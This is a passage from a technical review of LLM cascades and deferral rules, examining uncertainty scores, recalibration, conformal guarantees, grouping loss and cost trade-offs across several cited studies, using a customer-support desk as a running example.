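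The cost of the score itself is also easy to overlook. If the small model answers k times per question, the system escalates a share e of the questions, and a call to the larger model costs γ times as much as one small answer, the cascade is cheaper than always calling the larger model only if

k + eγ < γ, or γ > k / (1 − e).

On GSM8K, escalating the 56% of problems with the highest semantic entropy to a larger model raised accuracy to 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for random escalation and 48.4% for the larger model alone. But measuring entropy took ten small-model answers per problem, so this uses less compute than the larger model alone only if each of the larger model's answers takes at least 23 times as much compute as a small-model answer. Pishehvar and colleagues put the ratio at about 12, based on the number of parameters. With five answers per problem and token probabilities added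 to the score, a cascade reached 50.8% accuracy using the compute of 9.8 small-model answers per problem, against 12 for the larger model alone. The gain in accuracy over the larger model was only six problems out of 250, and they chose the operating point on those same problems.

The last mistake they list is generalising from one set of questions. On the arithmetic problems, low token probabilities were worse than chance at finding the small model's errors, with an AUROC of 0.43 in both runs. The AUROC was 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.857 in an earlier pilot with 15 questions.

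Pishehvar and colleagues' positive result needs the same caution, because it comes from a single pair of models on GSM8K. It held up on 150 other GSM8K problems, with an AUROC of 0.863 for the small model's errors. But the larger model's accuracy of 48.4% is surprisingly low, given that the smaller Llama 3 8B reached 73.9% on GSM8K in Leng and colleagues' experiments. Pishehvar and colleagues limited replies to 256 tokens and took the last number in each as the answer. If the limit cut off some longer solutions, the last number would have varied between samples, and semantic entropy would partly have reflected whether answers were unfinished.

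### Predicting the larger model's success before calling it

The best rule requires the system to estimate q₂ without running the larger model. To do this, Pishehvar and colleagues ran both models on a set of questions and stored the results. For a new question, the system finds the most similar stored questions and estimates q₂ with a weighted vote on whether the larger model got them right.

Looking up a question's stored neighbours predicted the larger model's success with an AUROC of 0.908 on the arithmetic problems, but only 0.518 on GSM8K, barely above chance. The drop was expected, because the neighbours predicted an arithmetic problem's difficulty almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, so the lookup was mostly an indirect way of estimating difficulty from the question. The wording of GSM8K questions reveals much less about their difficulty, and the correlation was 0.23.

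The lookup still had some ability to identify the small model's errors on GSM8K (AUROC 0.607). Escalating 56% of the problems this way costs 6.8 units per problem, or about 7.2 including the small model's answers to the rest, compared with 12 for always calling the larger model. The paper estimates that these savings offset the initial cost of the 150-problem stock after about 635 questions. The comparison covers cost and AUROC, but not the accuracy of the resulting cascade.

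The small model's activations may contain more information than the wording of the question. In a related experiment, the same authors trained a probe on the activations to predict when escalation would help. Combining the probe with semantic entropy raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.895. The cascade's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, but the test set had only 26 questions, so this gain is one more correct answer.

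Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, train a separate small model, or proxy, to estimate the larger model's confidence from the question alone. They note that Jitkrittum and colleagues' learned rules use only the small model's output, and that these rules improved little on a threshold in the experiments with images. Their method has three steps:

1. They run the larger model once on a set of training questions, sort its answers into ten groups by the entropy of its output, and compute the accuracy of each group. The proxy learns to predict this accuracy from the text of the question.
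2. For the small model, they record how probable each option looks at several of its layers, instead of only at the last one. This shows how early the model settled on its answer and whether it wavered.
3. A simple classifier combines both kinds of information and predicts whether the small model is wrong and the larger one right. The system escalates if the predicted probability is above a threshold.

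Warren and Dras tested this on multiple-choice questions, with LLaMA-2 13B as the small model and LLaMA-2 70B as the larger one. They report that it reduced the number of questions passed to the larger model by up to 42.5%. Some of the improvement came from the information from the small model's layers, which helped even without the proxy. A proxy given only the question also has to predict from its wording how hard it will be for the larger model, and in the lookup experiment on GSM8K the wording had almost no predictive value.

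## Do calibrated routers and statistical guarantees make cascades reliable?

Calibrated routers and statistical guarantees can make a cascade's errors more predictable, but published tests don't show that these cascades reliably beat a single well-chosen model. Some methods recalibrate the small model's score before setting a threshold, and others retrain the small model to give low confidence scores when it is wrong. A third group sets thresholds with a statistical guarantee.

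### Recalibrating before setting the threshold

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) tests a cascade on a photo search service. The models turn a short query into up to six fields, such as camera, lens and aperture. A model with 4 billion parameters tries each query first, and one with 12 billion handles those the system escalates.

The uncertainty score u is one minus the average margin of the answer's tokens. A token's margin is the gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at that position. An answer whose three tokens have margins of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.15 has a u of 0.32.

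Isotonic regression, fitted on 22,500 marked queries, converts u into the probability that the answer contains an error. Kotte then ran both models on another 15,000 queries and chose the threshold that reached the target accuracy at the lowest cost. Kotte used the remaining 37,500 for testing.

Kotte proves that, among all rules that use only u, a threshold reaches the target at the lowest cost under three assumptions:

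- The larger model costs more per query.
- The larger model is equally accurate whichever queries the system escalates.
- The calibrated probabilities are exactly right.

The second assumption matters most, because it removes the main difficulty in the optimal escalation rule, which is that the larger model helps more on some questions than on others. Kotte checked this assumption using F1, a measure that counts both wrong and missing fields. The larger model scored 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries. These scores are close, but an average could hide differences among the escalated queries. The third assumption can hold only approximately. Kotte's bound on the expected ECE shrinks with the cube root of the number of marked queries, so halving the bound takes eight times as many marked queries.

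The small model alone had an F1 of 0.847. The larger one had an F1 of 0.932, but its measured running time was 3.02 times as long. The table compares four ways of reaching an F1 of 0.91. Its last two columns are calculated from Kotte's figures.

| Rule | Reported cost | Share escalated | Cost if the small model's run always counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCCI | 2.08 | 53% | 2.61 |
| Conformal threshold on raw u | 2.18 | 58% | 2.76 |
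| Tuned confidence threshold | 2.24 | 61% | 2.85 |
| Threshold on entropy | 2.31 | 65% | 2.96 |

Kotte reports a saving of 31% over the larger model alone. But for an escalated query, the cost formula counts only the larger model's run, although the small model has to answer first to produce u. Counting both runs reduces the saving to 13%. Randomly sending 74% of queries straight to the larger model and the rest to the small one would do slightly better, with an F1 of about 0.91 at a cost of about 2.50.

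The comparison also provides little evidence about calibration. UCCI and the conformal baseline both rank queries by u, and isotonic regression can't reverse that order, so they should cost nearly the same at the same accuracy. The 0.10 difference in cost corresponds to escalating 5% more queries, which would change F1 by roughly half a point, and rounding could hide a change that small. The entropy baseline uses a different score, so its higher cost may reflect a worse ranking. Kotte concludes that calibration deserves more engineering effort than threshold tuning, but these results don't separate the effects of the two.

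Kotte reports that the ECE, measured on the calibration set, fell from 0.12 to 0.03. An isotonic curve should have an ECE of zero on the answers it was fitted to, so it is unclear what the 0.03 measures.

### Cascades of guardrails

A guardrail is a model that checks text for harmful content before a system accepts or returns it. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (2026) tests 18 guardrails from four families, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on 10 harm-detection benchmarks. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 6% to 28%. Isotonic regression, Platt scaling and temperature scaling brought the ECE below 2.5% in most cases. A cascade that deferred from a 2-billion-parameter guardrail to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy and cut inference cost by 55%.

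That saving is relative to running the larger guardrail on every message, so it reflects the whole cascade and not calibration alone. If a correction rescales one guardrail's confidence in its verdicts without changing the order of the scores, a suitable threshold on the raw scores would escalate the same messages.

Recalibration can change the order of messages in two other ways. One occurs when several guardrails are combined and each is recalibrated separately. Suppose guardrail A's verdicts with a score of 0.90 are right 80% of the time, and guardrail B's verdicts with a score of 0.80 are right 95% of the time. A shared threshold of 0.85 keeps A's verdicts and escalates B's. Recalibration changes A's score to 0.80 and B's to 0.95, so the same threshold then escalates A's verdicts and keeps B's.

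The other is to correct the probability of harm instead of the confidence in the verdict. Suppose a guardrail gives one message a 0.90 probability of being harmful and another 0.20. Its confidence is 0.90 in the first verdict ("harmful") and 0.80 in the second ("safe"). If a Platt curve changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.05, the confidences become 0.60 and 0.95. The first message is still rated more harmful, but the guardrail is now less confident in that verdict than in the second, so the correction can change which message the system escalates. Temperature scaling can't reverse the order of confidence, because whichever probability is farther from 0.5 stays farther from it.

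### Training the small model to be unsure when it is wrong

Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, change the small model itself, which can improve the ranking. They first train it on the task in the ordinary way, then fine-tune it with a loss called Gatekeeper. For a batch of N questions with C options each, the loss is

α × (1/N) Σ −log(probability of the correct option), summed over questions the model gets right,

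plus

(1 − α) × (1/N) Σ Σⱼ pⱼ log(C·pⱼ), summed over questions it gets wrong.

The first part of the loss rewards confidence in right answers. The second is zero when the model spreads its probability evenly and grows as it favours any option. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and each of the three other options 0.1, the second part adds 0.45 before weighting. For generated text, the same loss applies to each token, depending on whether the model's most likely token matches the reference.

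A weight α between 0 and 1 balances the two parts of the loss, and a lower α puts more emphasis on the second part, which removes confidence from wrong answers. That part doesn't use the correct answer, so the model can learn to have low confidence on hard questions instead of learning to answer them. The confidence that minimizes the loss also depends on α, so the scores aren't necessarily calibrated and may still need a Platt curve.

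The language experiments used Gemma 2B as the small model and Gemma 7B as the larger one, both already fine-tuned on the task, and tested them on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and GSM8K. A low α better separated right answers from wrong ones but lowered the small model's accuracy, while a high α preserved accuracy but barely improved the separation. Experiments with images showed the same trade-off. Prompting the model to be less confident when unsure, or to answer "N" if it chose, did not reliably help.

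Rabanser and colleagues score deferral by how much of the possible gain over random escalation a cascade achieves, averaged over all escalation rates. A score of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is ideal. They report that tuning multiplied the score by seven on ARC-Easy and by ten on ARC-Challenge. Since the score can't exceed 1, the untuned model must have scored at most about 0.14 and 0.10, so its confidence was little better than random for deciding what to escalate.

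A higher deferral measure doesn't guarantee a more accurate cascade, because the measure adjusts for the small model's accuracy. Suppose the larger model is right 90% of the time and the small one 70%, with a deferral measure of 0.3. Tuning raises the measure to 0.6 but lowers the small model's accuracy to 60%. If the larger model is right whenever the small one is, as the researchers assume, the cascade's accuracy averaged over all escalation rates falls from 82.1% to 80.4%. A support desk should therefore compare the whole cascade's accuracy before and after tuning, at the escalation rate it plans to use.

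### A small conformal example

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a score, and limits how often the set misses the correct one. Suppose the desk marks nine multiple-choice questions and accepts a miss rate α of 20%. For each question, it samples the model ten times and counts how many samples give the correct answer. Sorted from highest to lowest, the counts are

10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 6, 4, 1.

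The rule takes position (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8, rounding up if necessary. The eighth count is 4, so the set for a new question contains every answer that appears in at least four of that question's ten samples.

| Samples for A, B, C and D | Set | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | A | Accept A |
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | A and B | Escalate |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | Empty | Escalate |

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new question could equally well have been any of the ten. Its count for the correct answer is then equally likely to take any position in the combined list. It falls below the eighth-highest of the nine original counts at most 20% of the time, so the set contains the correct answer at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

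The 80% guarantee applies to all questions together, so more than 20% of the accepted answers can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 questions produce 500 sets with several answers, all containing the correct one, and 500 sets with a single answer, of which 200 are wrong. Only 20% of all the sets miss the correct answer, but if the system accepts just the single answers, 40% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

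### Escalating when more than one answer remains

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) applies this test at every stage of a cascade. Each model answers 16 times, and the cascade stops at the first model whose set contains exactly one answer. If the last model's set has several answers or none, the cascade returns an answer anyway, without a guarantee.

With K models, the probability of accepting a wrong answer is at most Kα, because each stage can contribute at most α. A desk with two models and an error limit of 10% would therefore set α to 5%. The bound falls from Kα to α if the sets omit the correct answer no more often among the questions accepted at each stage than they do overall. This condition can fail, as in the example of 1,000 questions above, and Dou and colleagues don't test it directly.

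They tried pairs of models from four families on 18 multiple-choice benchmarks, 72 combinations in all. With α at 10%, the miss rate was never above 13.8%, well within the 20% bound. But it was zero in 22 combinations, and on some benchmarks this was because the sets kept all or nearly all the options. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the small Llama model's typical set contained all ten options, so it included the right answer but didn't help to choose it.

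On five benchmarks, none of the small models' answers were accepted at this setting, so the cascade ran both models on every question. In the study, the larger model costs 2.7 times as much as the small one, so a cascade is cheaper than the larger model alone only if more than 37% (1/2.7) of the small model's answers are accepted. With the Llama models on MMLU, 31% were accepted. The cascade cost 2.86 times as much as the small model, compared with 2.70 times for the larger model alone, and its accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 74.8%.

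Dou and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than the best ordinary cascade in 49 combinations, less accurate in 17 and tied in six. The differences ranged from 4.6 percentage points better to 4.5 worse. They used the test questions to choose among 15 settings for their method and 12 for its rivals, so some of the small wins may be luck.

Their explanation for the gains is also doubtful. They argue that the set improves on a majority vote by filtering out rare answers. But the most common answer is always in the set unless the set is empty, and the method returns the most common answer in the set. Apart from ties, this is the same as a majority vote. On MMLU-Pro, the Llama cascade escalated every question, so filtering can't explain why its reported accuracy on the hardest questions was 7.2%, compared with 3.4% for a vote among the larger model's samples.

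### Dividing an error budget among stages

In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each stage its own share of the error budget. They count a stage's wrong accepted answers as a share of all questions, including those the stage never sees. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate on accepted answers is 20%, but it adds only 2% to the cascade's error rate. No question is accepted twice, so the stages' contributions add up to the cascade's total error rate.

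The method, CompCRC, uses separate data for three steps:

1. It builds candidate cascades, each with confidence thresholds and a division of the budget. One way of dividing the budget gives cheaper models a larger share.
2. It picks the candidate with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy.
3. It runs the chosen cascade on n new marked questions for each stage and counts the wrong answers m that the stage accepts. The stage passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than its share of the budget.

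The system uses the cascade only if every stage passes. Otherwise, it switches to a fallback chosen in advance.

The added 1 counts the next question as a wrong accepted answer. Let S be the number of wrong accepted answers among the n marked questions and one future question. If we leave out any one of these n + 1 questions and run the check on the rest, it can pass only if S/(n + 1) is within the stage's share, because the omitted question adds at most one error. Each question is equally likely to be the future one, so the probability that the stage passes the check and then accepts a wrong answer to the future question is also within that share. Adding the shares across stages gives the total budget.

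This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of marked questions, so a particular cascade that passes may still exceed its budget. Shen's Clopper-Pearson certificate is stricter because it limits the chance of approving a cascade that exceeds its budget to 5%.

Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B on 300 test questions from each of three benchmarks. Their main results use a budget of 45%, which would allow the cascade to accept wrong answers to up to 45% of all questions. The smallest budgets that passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text. The table compares the cascade with its middle model used alone. Costs are relative to that of a simpler routing method on the same benchmark, which is set to 1.

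| Benchmark | Cascade accuracy | Cascade cost | GLM-4-9B accuracy | GLM-4-9B cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

The middle model was cheaper and more accurate on all three. CompCRC beat a version with one budget for the whole cascade by only 0.67 to 2 percentage points, or two to six questions out of 300.

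Sun and colleagues also ran a three-model Conformal Cascade on the same MMLU questions. It answered 85.0% correctly, the same as GLM-4-9B. But it used the equivalent of 34.6 small-model answers per question, compared with 1.67 for a single GLM-4-9B answer, because each model it called had to answer 16 times.

Checking each stage separately can show where a cascade fails, but it can also reject a cascade whose total error is acceptable. On GSM8K with a 25% error budget, the stages' corrected contributions added up to only 18%, but the cascade failed the check because its third stage had accepted 11 wrong answers in 384 questions, one more than its share allowed. A team that cares only about total error could check that instead.

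The guarantee also doesn't cover fallbacks. If no model accepts a question, the system returns the most confident answer it already has, and a mistake there doesn't count against the budget. A cascade that accepted no questions would therefore meet any budget while returning many wrong answers. This mattered little in these tests, because only three of the 900 questions reached that fallback. It would also matter less at a support desk that passes such questions to a member of staff.

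### When one group fails or the questions change

All of these guarantees average over questions. Suppose the desk lets the cascade accept wrong answers to at most 10% of questions. Half the questions are about passwords and half about overdraft fees, and the cascade accepts wrong answers to 1% of the password questions and 19% of the overdraft questions. The average is within the limit, but overdraft customers get almost all the wrong answers. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't protect subgroups and recommend calibrating separately for each group in high-stakes uses.

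The average also depends on the mix of questions. If overdraft questions rise to 80% of the total, wrong accepted answers rise to 15.4% of all questions. The guarantee no longer applies because the new questions aren't exchangeable with the marked ones.

*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied this problem on tasks from finance, customer service and law. Its system has four models, from the small DistilBERT to GPT-4 Turbo. A router picks a starting model for each query, and the system escalates the query if the answer's uncertainty is above a threshold. Uncertainty is the average, over the answer's tokens, of one minus the token's probability. Each task and model has its own threshold, set using 500 marked examples. Each threshold is meant to limit the inadequate answers that the system keeps instead of escalating to at most 5% of the model's queries.

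The paper gives three caveats. The guarantee applies on average, not to each query. It holds only if new queries resemble the marked ones. And 500 examples leave a margin of error, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 6.6% around the observed rate of 4.2%.

More seriously, the threshold rule as described doesn't provide the guarantee. It sets the threshold so that about 95% of the adequate answers fall below it, which limits unnecessary escalation but not the number of bad answers kept. Suppose 400 of the 500 marked answers are adequate and the uncertainty score doesn't distinguish them from the other 100. The system would keep about 95 of the inadequate answers, or 19% of all 500. The observed 4.2% is therefore a test result for these models and tasks, and the conformal argument gives no reason to expect it elsewhere.

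The table shows what happened when Guo, Wu and Yiu changed the queries. Quality and cost are relative to using GPT-4 Turbo for everything.

| Change | Inadequate answers kept | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 97.1% | 15.9% |
| Different mix of tasks | 5.4% | 96.7% | 19.2% |
| Different difficulty | 6.8% | 96.3% | 21.4% |
| Different domain | 8.1% | 95.8% | 24.8% |

All three changes pushed the rate above the 5% target. Quality fell only slightly, partly because the system escalated more queries, which also raised the cost.

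To save a little more, the researchers grouped the escalated queries, trained the cheaper models on GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the most important groups, and then retrained the router and reset the thresholds. This reduced the relative cost from 20.3% to 15.9%, while training on the same amount of randomly chosen data reduced it to 18.4%.

They also ran an eight-week pilot at a company's customer service division, with about 5,000 queries a day. They recalibrated the thresholds every week, and the rate of inadequate answers stayed at 4.8%. The system cost 58% less than using the most expensive model for every query. Two experts judged 2.6% of 500 sampled replies unacceptable, compared with 1.8% before the pilot. The pilot had no randomised comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. It also doesn't show whether the rate of inadequate answers would have stayed steady without weekly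 recalibration. A support desk that copies the method would have to keep marking new replies to recalibrate the thresholds.

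## Does locating a score's errors lead to better deferral?

Locating a score's errors improves deferral if those errors put questions on the wrong side of the threshold and the system can recognise such questions in advance. The evidence for this is fairly strong when a system decides which replies to send and which to pass to a person. For cascades, the evidence comes mainly from one experiment with census data, and simpler explanations could account for part of the gain.

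### What a wrong probability costs

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) compares a system's decisions with the best decisions possible from the same information if the true probabilities were known. The difference in expected loss is the excess decision risk, or regret. *DEUP* (2021) argued that excess risk is a sound measure of a model's epistemic uncertainty.

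At the support desk, where a wrong reply costs 10 and a deferral costs 1, the excess risk of a decision about a reply with a probability p of being right is

10 × |p − 0.9| if the score leads to the worse decision, and 0 otherwise.

This is the same formula as for the loss from miscalibration, except that p is now the reply's own chance of being right instead of the accuracy of all replies with the same score.

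Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the best rule using only the score is to recalibrate it and then apply the threshold derived from the costs. This lets them split the excess risk into calibration regret, which recalibration removes, and grouping regret, which remains because questions with different true probabilities share a score.

Suppose the model gives all 1,000 replies a score of 0.95. As before, 95% of the 500 password replies and 65% of the 500 overdraft replies are right.

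| Scores used with a threshold of 0.9 | Replies sent | Total cost | Excess over the best decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, 0.95 for all | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,250 |
| Recalibrated, 0.80 for all | 0 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Separate, 0.95 and 0.65 | 500 | 750 | 0 |

The calibration regret is 1,000 and the grouping regret is 250. With the raw scores, the whole excess comes from overdraft replies, at 2.5 each. After recalibration, it comes from password replies that the desk defers needlessly, at 0.5 each. The single curve greatly reduces the total excess but worsens the decisions about password replies.

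### When grouping loss affects decisions

The grouping loss alone doesn't determine the grouping regret, because the regret also depends on which side of the threshold the true probabilities lie. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive limits that hold for any model and any data. Let c be the recalibrated score, t the threshold and G the grouping loss among replies with that score. In the desk's costs, the grouping regret per reply is at least

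10 × (G − V), or zero if that is negative,

and at most

5 × (√(G + (c − t)²) − |c − t|).

V is the largest grouping loss that can be harmless. For a recalibrated score c and a threshold t, it equals c(t − c) if c is below t and (1 − c)(c − t) if c is above t. With a score of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.90, V is 0.08. The grouping loss reaches this value harmlessly if eight-ninths of the replies with that score have a 0.9 probability of being right and the rest have no chance, because the desk then loses nothing by deferring them all.

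In the password and overdraft example, G is 0.0225, so the limits are 0 and 0.40 per reply. The actual regret of 0.25 lies between them.

The same spread of probabilities matters more near the threshold. In the earlier example, two groups share a score of 0.80 but are right 75% and 85% of the time, and sharing the score adds no cost. If they share a score of 0.90 and are right 85% and 95% of the time, it adds 0.25 per reply, whether the desk sends them all or defers them all. The grouping loss is 0.0025 in both cases. A desk that can mark only a few replies should therefore look for groups among replies with recalibrated scores near 0.9.

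### Predicting which correction is worth its price

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether estimates of the two regrets predict how much a correction saves. They used six pre-trained language models to detect hate speech in 14 datasets, with 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. The score was the probability that a text was hate speech. They estimated the grouping regret as the midpoint between its lower and upper limits.

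The estimated calibration regret explained 88% of the variation in the benefit of recalibration with isotonic regression. The ECE and three other measures of calibration explained very little. This is partly a result of the study's design, because a model's ECE is the same at all 11 thresholds and so could not have explained how the benefit changes with the threshold. That is also a practical reason to prefer the regret when the threshold is known.

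They then tried methods that use more than the score. One fine-tuned the model's last layer, and two others trained a separate program on the model's scores and its internal representation of the text. The estimated grouping regret explained about half of the variation in how much these methods improved on isotonic regression, while no standard measure explained more than a tenth. The sum of the two regrets explained 83% of the variation in the total benefit of fine-tuning.

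More elaborate recalibration curves did not help. Isotonic regression saved more than the four other recalibration methods and ran at least ten times as fast. Fine-tuning and the separate programs saved even more, but one of the programs took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also propose grouping loss adaptive recalibration, which takes less computation. It divides the cases into regions and replaces each score with the share of positive cases among those with a similar score in the same region. It can reuse the regions from the estimate of grouping loss. Its gains were smaller than those of fine-tuning, and, like the group-by-group curves of Chen and colleagues, it needs enough marked cases in every region.

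### A tree fitted to the leftover errors

The estimator from *Beyond Calibration* looks for groups separately within each bin of scores. If overdraft replies are overconfident by ten percentage points at every score, the estimator has to find this pattern separately in each of the 15 bins, using about a fifteenth of the data each time. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) removes the bins and estimates excess risk for individual questions.

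Their abstract and Varoquaux's slides outline the method. Most of the finer details and figures below come from an unofficial summary under the same title on Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, so they are less certain. According to the summary, the method works as follows:

1. Fit a Platt curve on 10% of the marked cases.
2. For each other case, subtract the recalibrated score from the outcome (1 or 0). The result is its leftover error.
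3. On 40% of the cases, fit a decision tree that sorts cases with similar leftover errors into the same group, or leaf. Each leaf holds at least 15 cases.
4. Use the remaining 50% for evaluation.

As in the binned method, the tree's splits and the averages in its leaves come from different cases. The grouping loss estimate is

Σ (share of cases in the leaf) × (average error² − variance of the errors / number of cases in the leaf).

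The subtraction again corrects for chance. For the desk, the recalibrated score is 0.80, so the average leftover error is +0.15 for password replies and −0.15 for overdraft replies. If there are 100 replies of each kind, with exactly these averages, the estimate is 0.0211, compared with 0.0225 without the subtraction.

Without bins, one leaf can group overdraft replies that have many different scores. For any given tree, the estimate is again a lower bound on the grouping loss. Melo and colleagues show that under certain conditions it approaches the full grouping loss as the amount of data grows. Papernotes describes a test on a weather dataset with more than 16 million records, adapted so that the true grouping loss was known to be 0.0041. The new estimate approached this value from below and, with the same amount of data, captured more of it than the binned method did.

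If the shape of the Platt curve doesn't suit the scores, some calibration error remains, and the tree can count it as grouping loss.

To estimate a question's excess risk, the system first computes a corrected score by adding the average error of the question's leaf to the recalibrated score. An overdraft reply with a raw score of 0.95 has a recalibrated score of 0.80 and a corrected score of 0.65. The desk would send this reply based on the raw score but defer it based on the corrected score, so the estimated excess risk is 10 × |0.65 − 0.9| = 2.5. For a password reply with a corrected score of 0.95, both scores lead to the same decision, so the estimate is zero.

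These individual estimates are much noisier than the overall grouping loss. If the replies in a leaf are right 95% of the time, a sample of 15 will have accuracy below 90% about 17% of the time. The desk would then defer a reliable group. Larger leaves reduce this risk but may mix groups that the desk wants to separate.

### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Melo and colleagues applied the estimator to questions whose answers are inherently uncertain. According to Papernotes, they tested 27 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on five tasks from the American Community Survey, which Cruz and colleagues also used for their income predictions. Substantial grouping loss remained after recalibration. For example, some models' scores underestimated how often experienced women with a graduate education had high incomes.

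In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, grouping loss fell as models got larger. The published abstract reports that it also fell with instruction tuning, and Papernotes describes the tuned models' loss as lower than or equal to that of the base models. But an earlier abstract reported that tuning amplified the loss. That version described the estimators as lower bounds, while the published one calls them estimators of the grouping loss itself. A change in the method may therefore explain the reversal, since a lower bound can rise when a tree captures more of the loss, even if the loss hasn't risen. The effect of model size appears in both versions, so it deserves more confidence than the effect of tuning.

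Tuning usually raises ECE, but it can lower grouping loss at the same time. Suppose a base model scores every support reply 0.80, while its tuned version scores password replies 0.99 and overdraft replies 0.90. For simplicity, assume both versions are right on 95% of password replies and 65% of overdraft replies.

| Model | ECE | Grouping loss | Brier score, raw | Brier score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
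| Base | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Tuned | 0.145 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.138 |

The tuned model's scores are worse as probabilities, but they separate the two topics, so a single curve can convert them to 0.95 and 0.65, which no curve can do for the base model's scores.

Some of Cruz and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Tuning raised the ECE of Llama 3 8B on the income task from 0.25 to 0.32 and its Brier score from 0.26 to 0.30. But it also raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.85, so the tuned scores contained more information about who had a high income. For Llama 3 70B, however, the AUROC stayed at 0.86. AUROC also does not measure grouping loss, so these figures make a fall in grouping loss plausible but do not show that it happened.

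### The Llama cascade

Melo and colleagues used the individual estimates to decide when a cascade should call a larger model. The cascade has four Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. It starts with the smallest and moves to the next whenever the estimated excess risk of the current model's decision is too high.

This rule can differ sharply from a confidence threshold. Suppose the task is to predict whether a person has a high income, and either kind of error has a loss of 1. The first person has a 55% chance of a high income, which is also the small model's estimate. Its prediction will be wrong 45% of the time, but no model with the same facts can do better, so the excess risk is zero. The second person has an 80% chance, but the small model estimates 10%, so it predicts a low income with 90% confidence. A better model could raise the chance of a correct prediction from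 20% to 80%, so the excess risk is 0.6. A confidence threshold would escalate the first person and keep the second.

In Varoquaux's slides, the cascade that estimates excess risk from both the calibration curve and grouping does better than the individual models, a router that predicts which model to use, and a cascade that uses the calibration curve alone. According to Papernotes, the task was income prediction, and the cascade was 4% more accurate than the 70-billion-parameter model at about 30% of its cost. Its advantage over the router and the calibration-only cascade was up to 2% at the same cost. An ordinary confidence threshold was ineffective.

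Beating the largest model is surprising for a cascade. When the cascade calls the largest model, it returns that model's answer, so the gain must come from cases where it stopped earlier. If the 4% means percentage points, and at most 30% of cases reached the largest model, the smaller models must have beaten it by about 4 to 6 points on the cases they answered.

A misplaced threshold in the largest model could explain much of this. Cruz and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B ranked people by income better than a logistic regression did, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.79. But its scores were so badly calibrated that only 69% of its predictions were correct, compared with 74% for the regression. Recalibrating Llama would probably raise its accuracy, and a cascade should have to outperform the recalibrated model.

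In a task with two possible predictions, the estimated excess risk is positive only if the corrected score leads to a different prediction from the raw one, so the system could switch to the corrected prediction instead of calling the larger model. For the second person above, it would predict a high income. Escalating is better only if the larger model is more accurate on such people than the corrected small model, so a test should compare the cascade with the small model and its tree alone.

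Finally, the tree needs data on people whose incomes are known, and a developer with such data could train an ordinary classifier. The accuracy axis in Varoquaux's chart runs from 62% to 74%. Cruz and colleagues trained XGBoost on 1.5 million records, and it reached 82% on the income task. Most developers will have far less labelled data, but the logistic regression reached 74% with the same data and costs almost nothing to run. The cascade is therefore more useful for testing the rule than for predicting incomes.

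### Does the larger model remove the avoidable error?

Excess risk measures how much the best possible model would improve on the small one. A larger model with the same information can't improve on the small one by more than that, so a question with no excess risk is never worth escalating. Even when excess risk is high, escalating is worthwhile only if the available larger model makes a better decision than the small one.

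Figures from Cruz and colleagues allow a rough test of this for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models. XGBoost had a Brier score of 0.13 on the income task, so the irreducible loss is at most about 0.13. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.30 and the 70-billion-parameter model 0.27. At least 0.17 of the smaller model's loss was therefore avoidable, and the larger model avoided only 0.03 of that.

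Recalibration could remove more, because the calibration loss is at least the square of the ECE, which for the smaller model is 0.32² = 0.10. A perfect calibration curve would lower the smaller model's Brier score to 0.20 or less, well below the larger model's uncorrected 0.27. The two models' AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.85 and 0.86, so on average the larger model offered little on this task that recalibrating the smaller one couldn't, although it could still help with particular groups of people.

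A larger model can also perform worse. Among the instruction-tuned Mixtral models, the 8x7B version predicted 78% of incomes correctly with a Brier score of 0.18, while the much larger 8x22B version predicted 76% correctly with a Brier score of 0.22. *Improving cascade routing for structured attribute generation with heterogeneous confidence* therefore doesn't assume that the larger model is better in every case, and attributes a cascade's value to the choice of when to call the larger model.

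A developer can check the premise with the same tree, which sorts marked questions into leaves by the small model's errors. The developer runs the larger model on those questions and compares the two models' accuracy in each leaf. This estimates the gain from escalation directly, as in the rules of Jitkrittum and colleagues. Suppose the small model gets 65% of overdraft questions right and the larger one gets 67%, because neither has the bank's new terms. The desk should then send those questions to staff.

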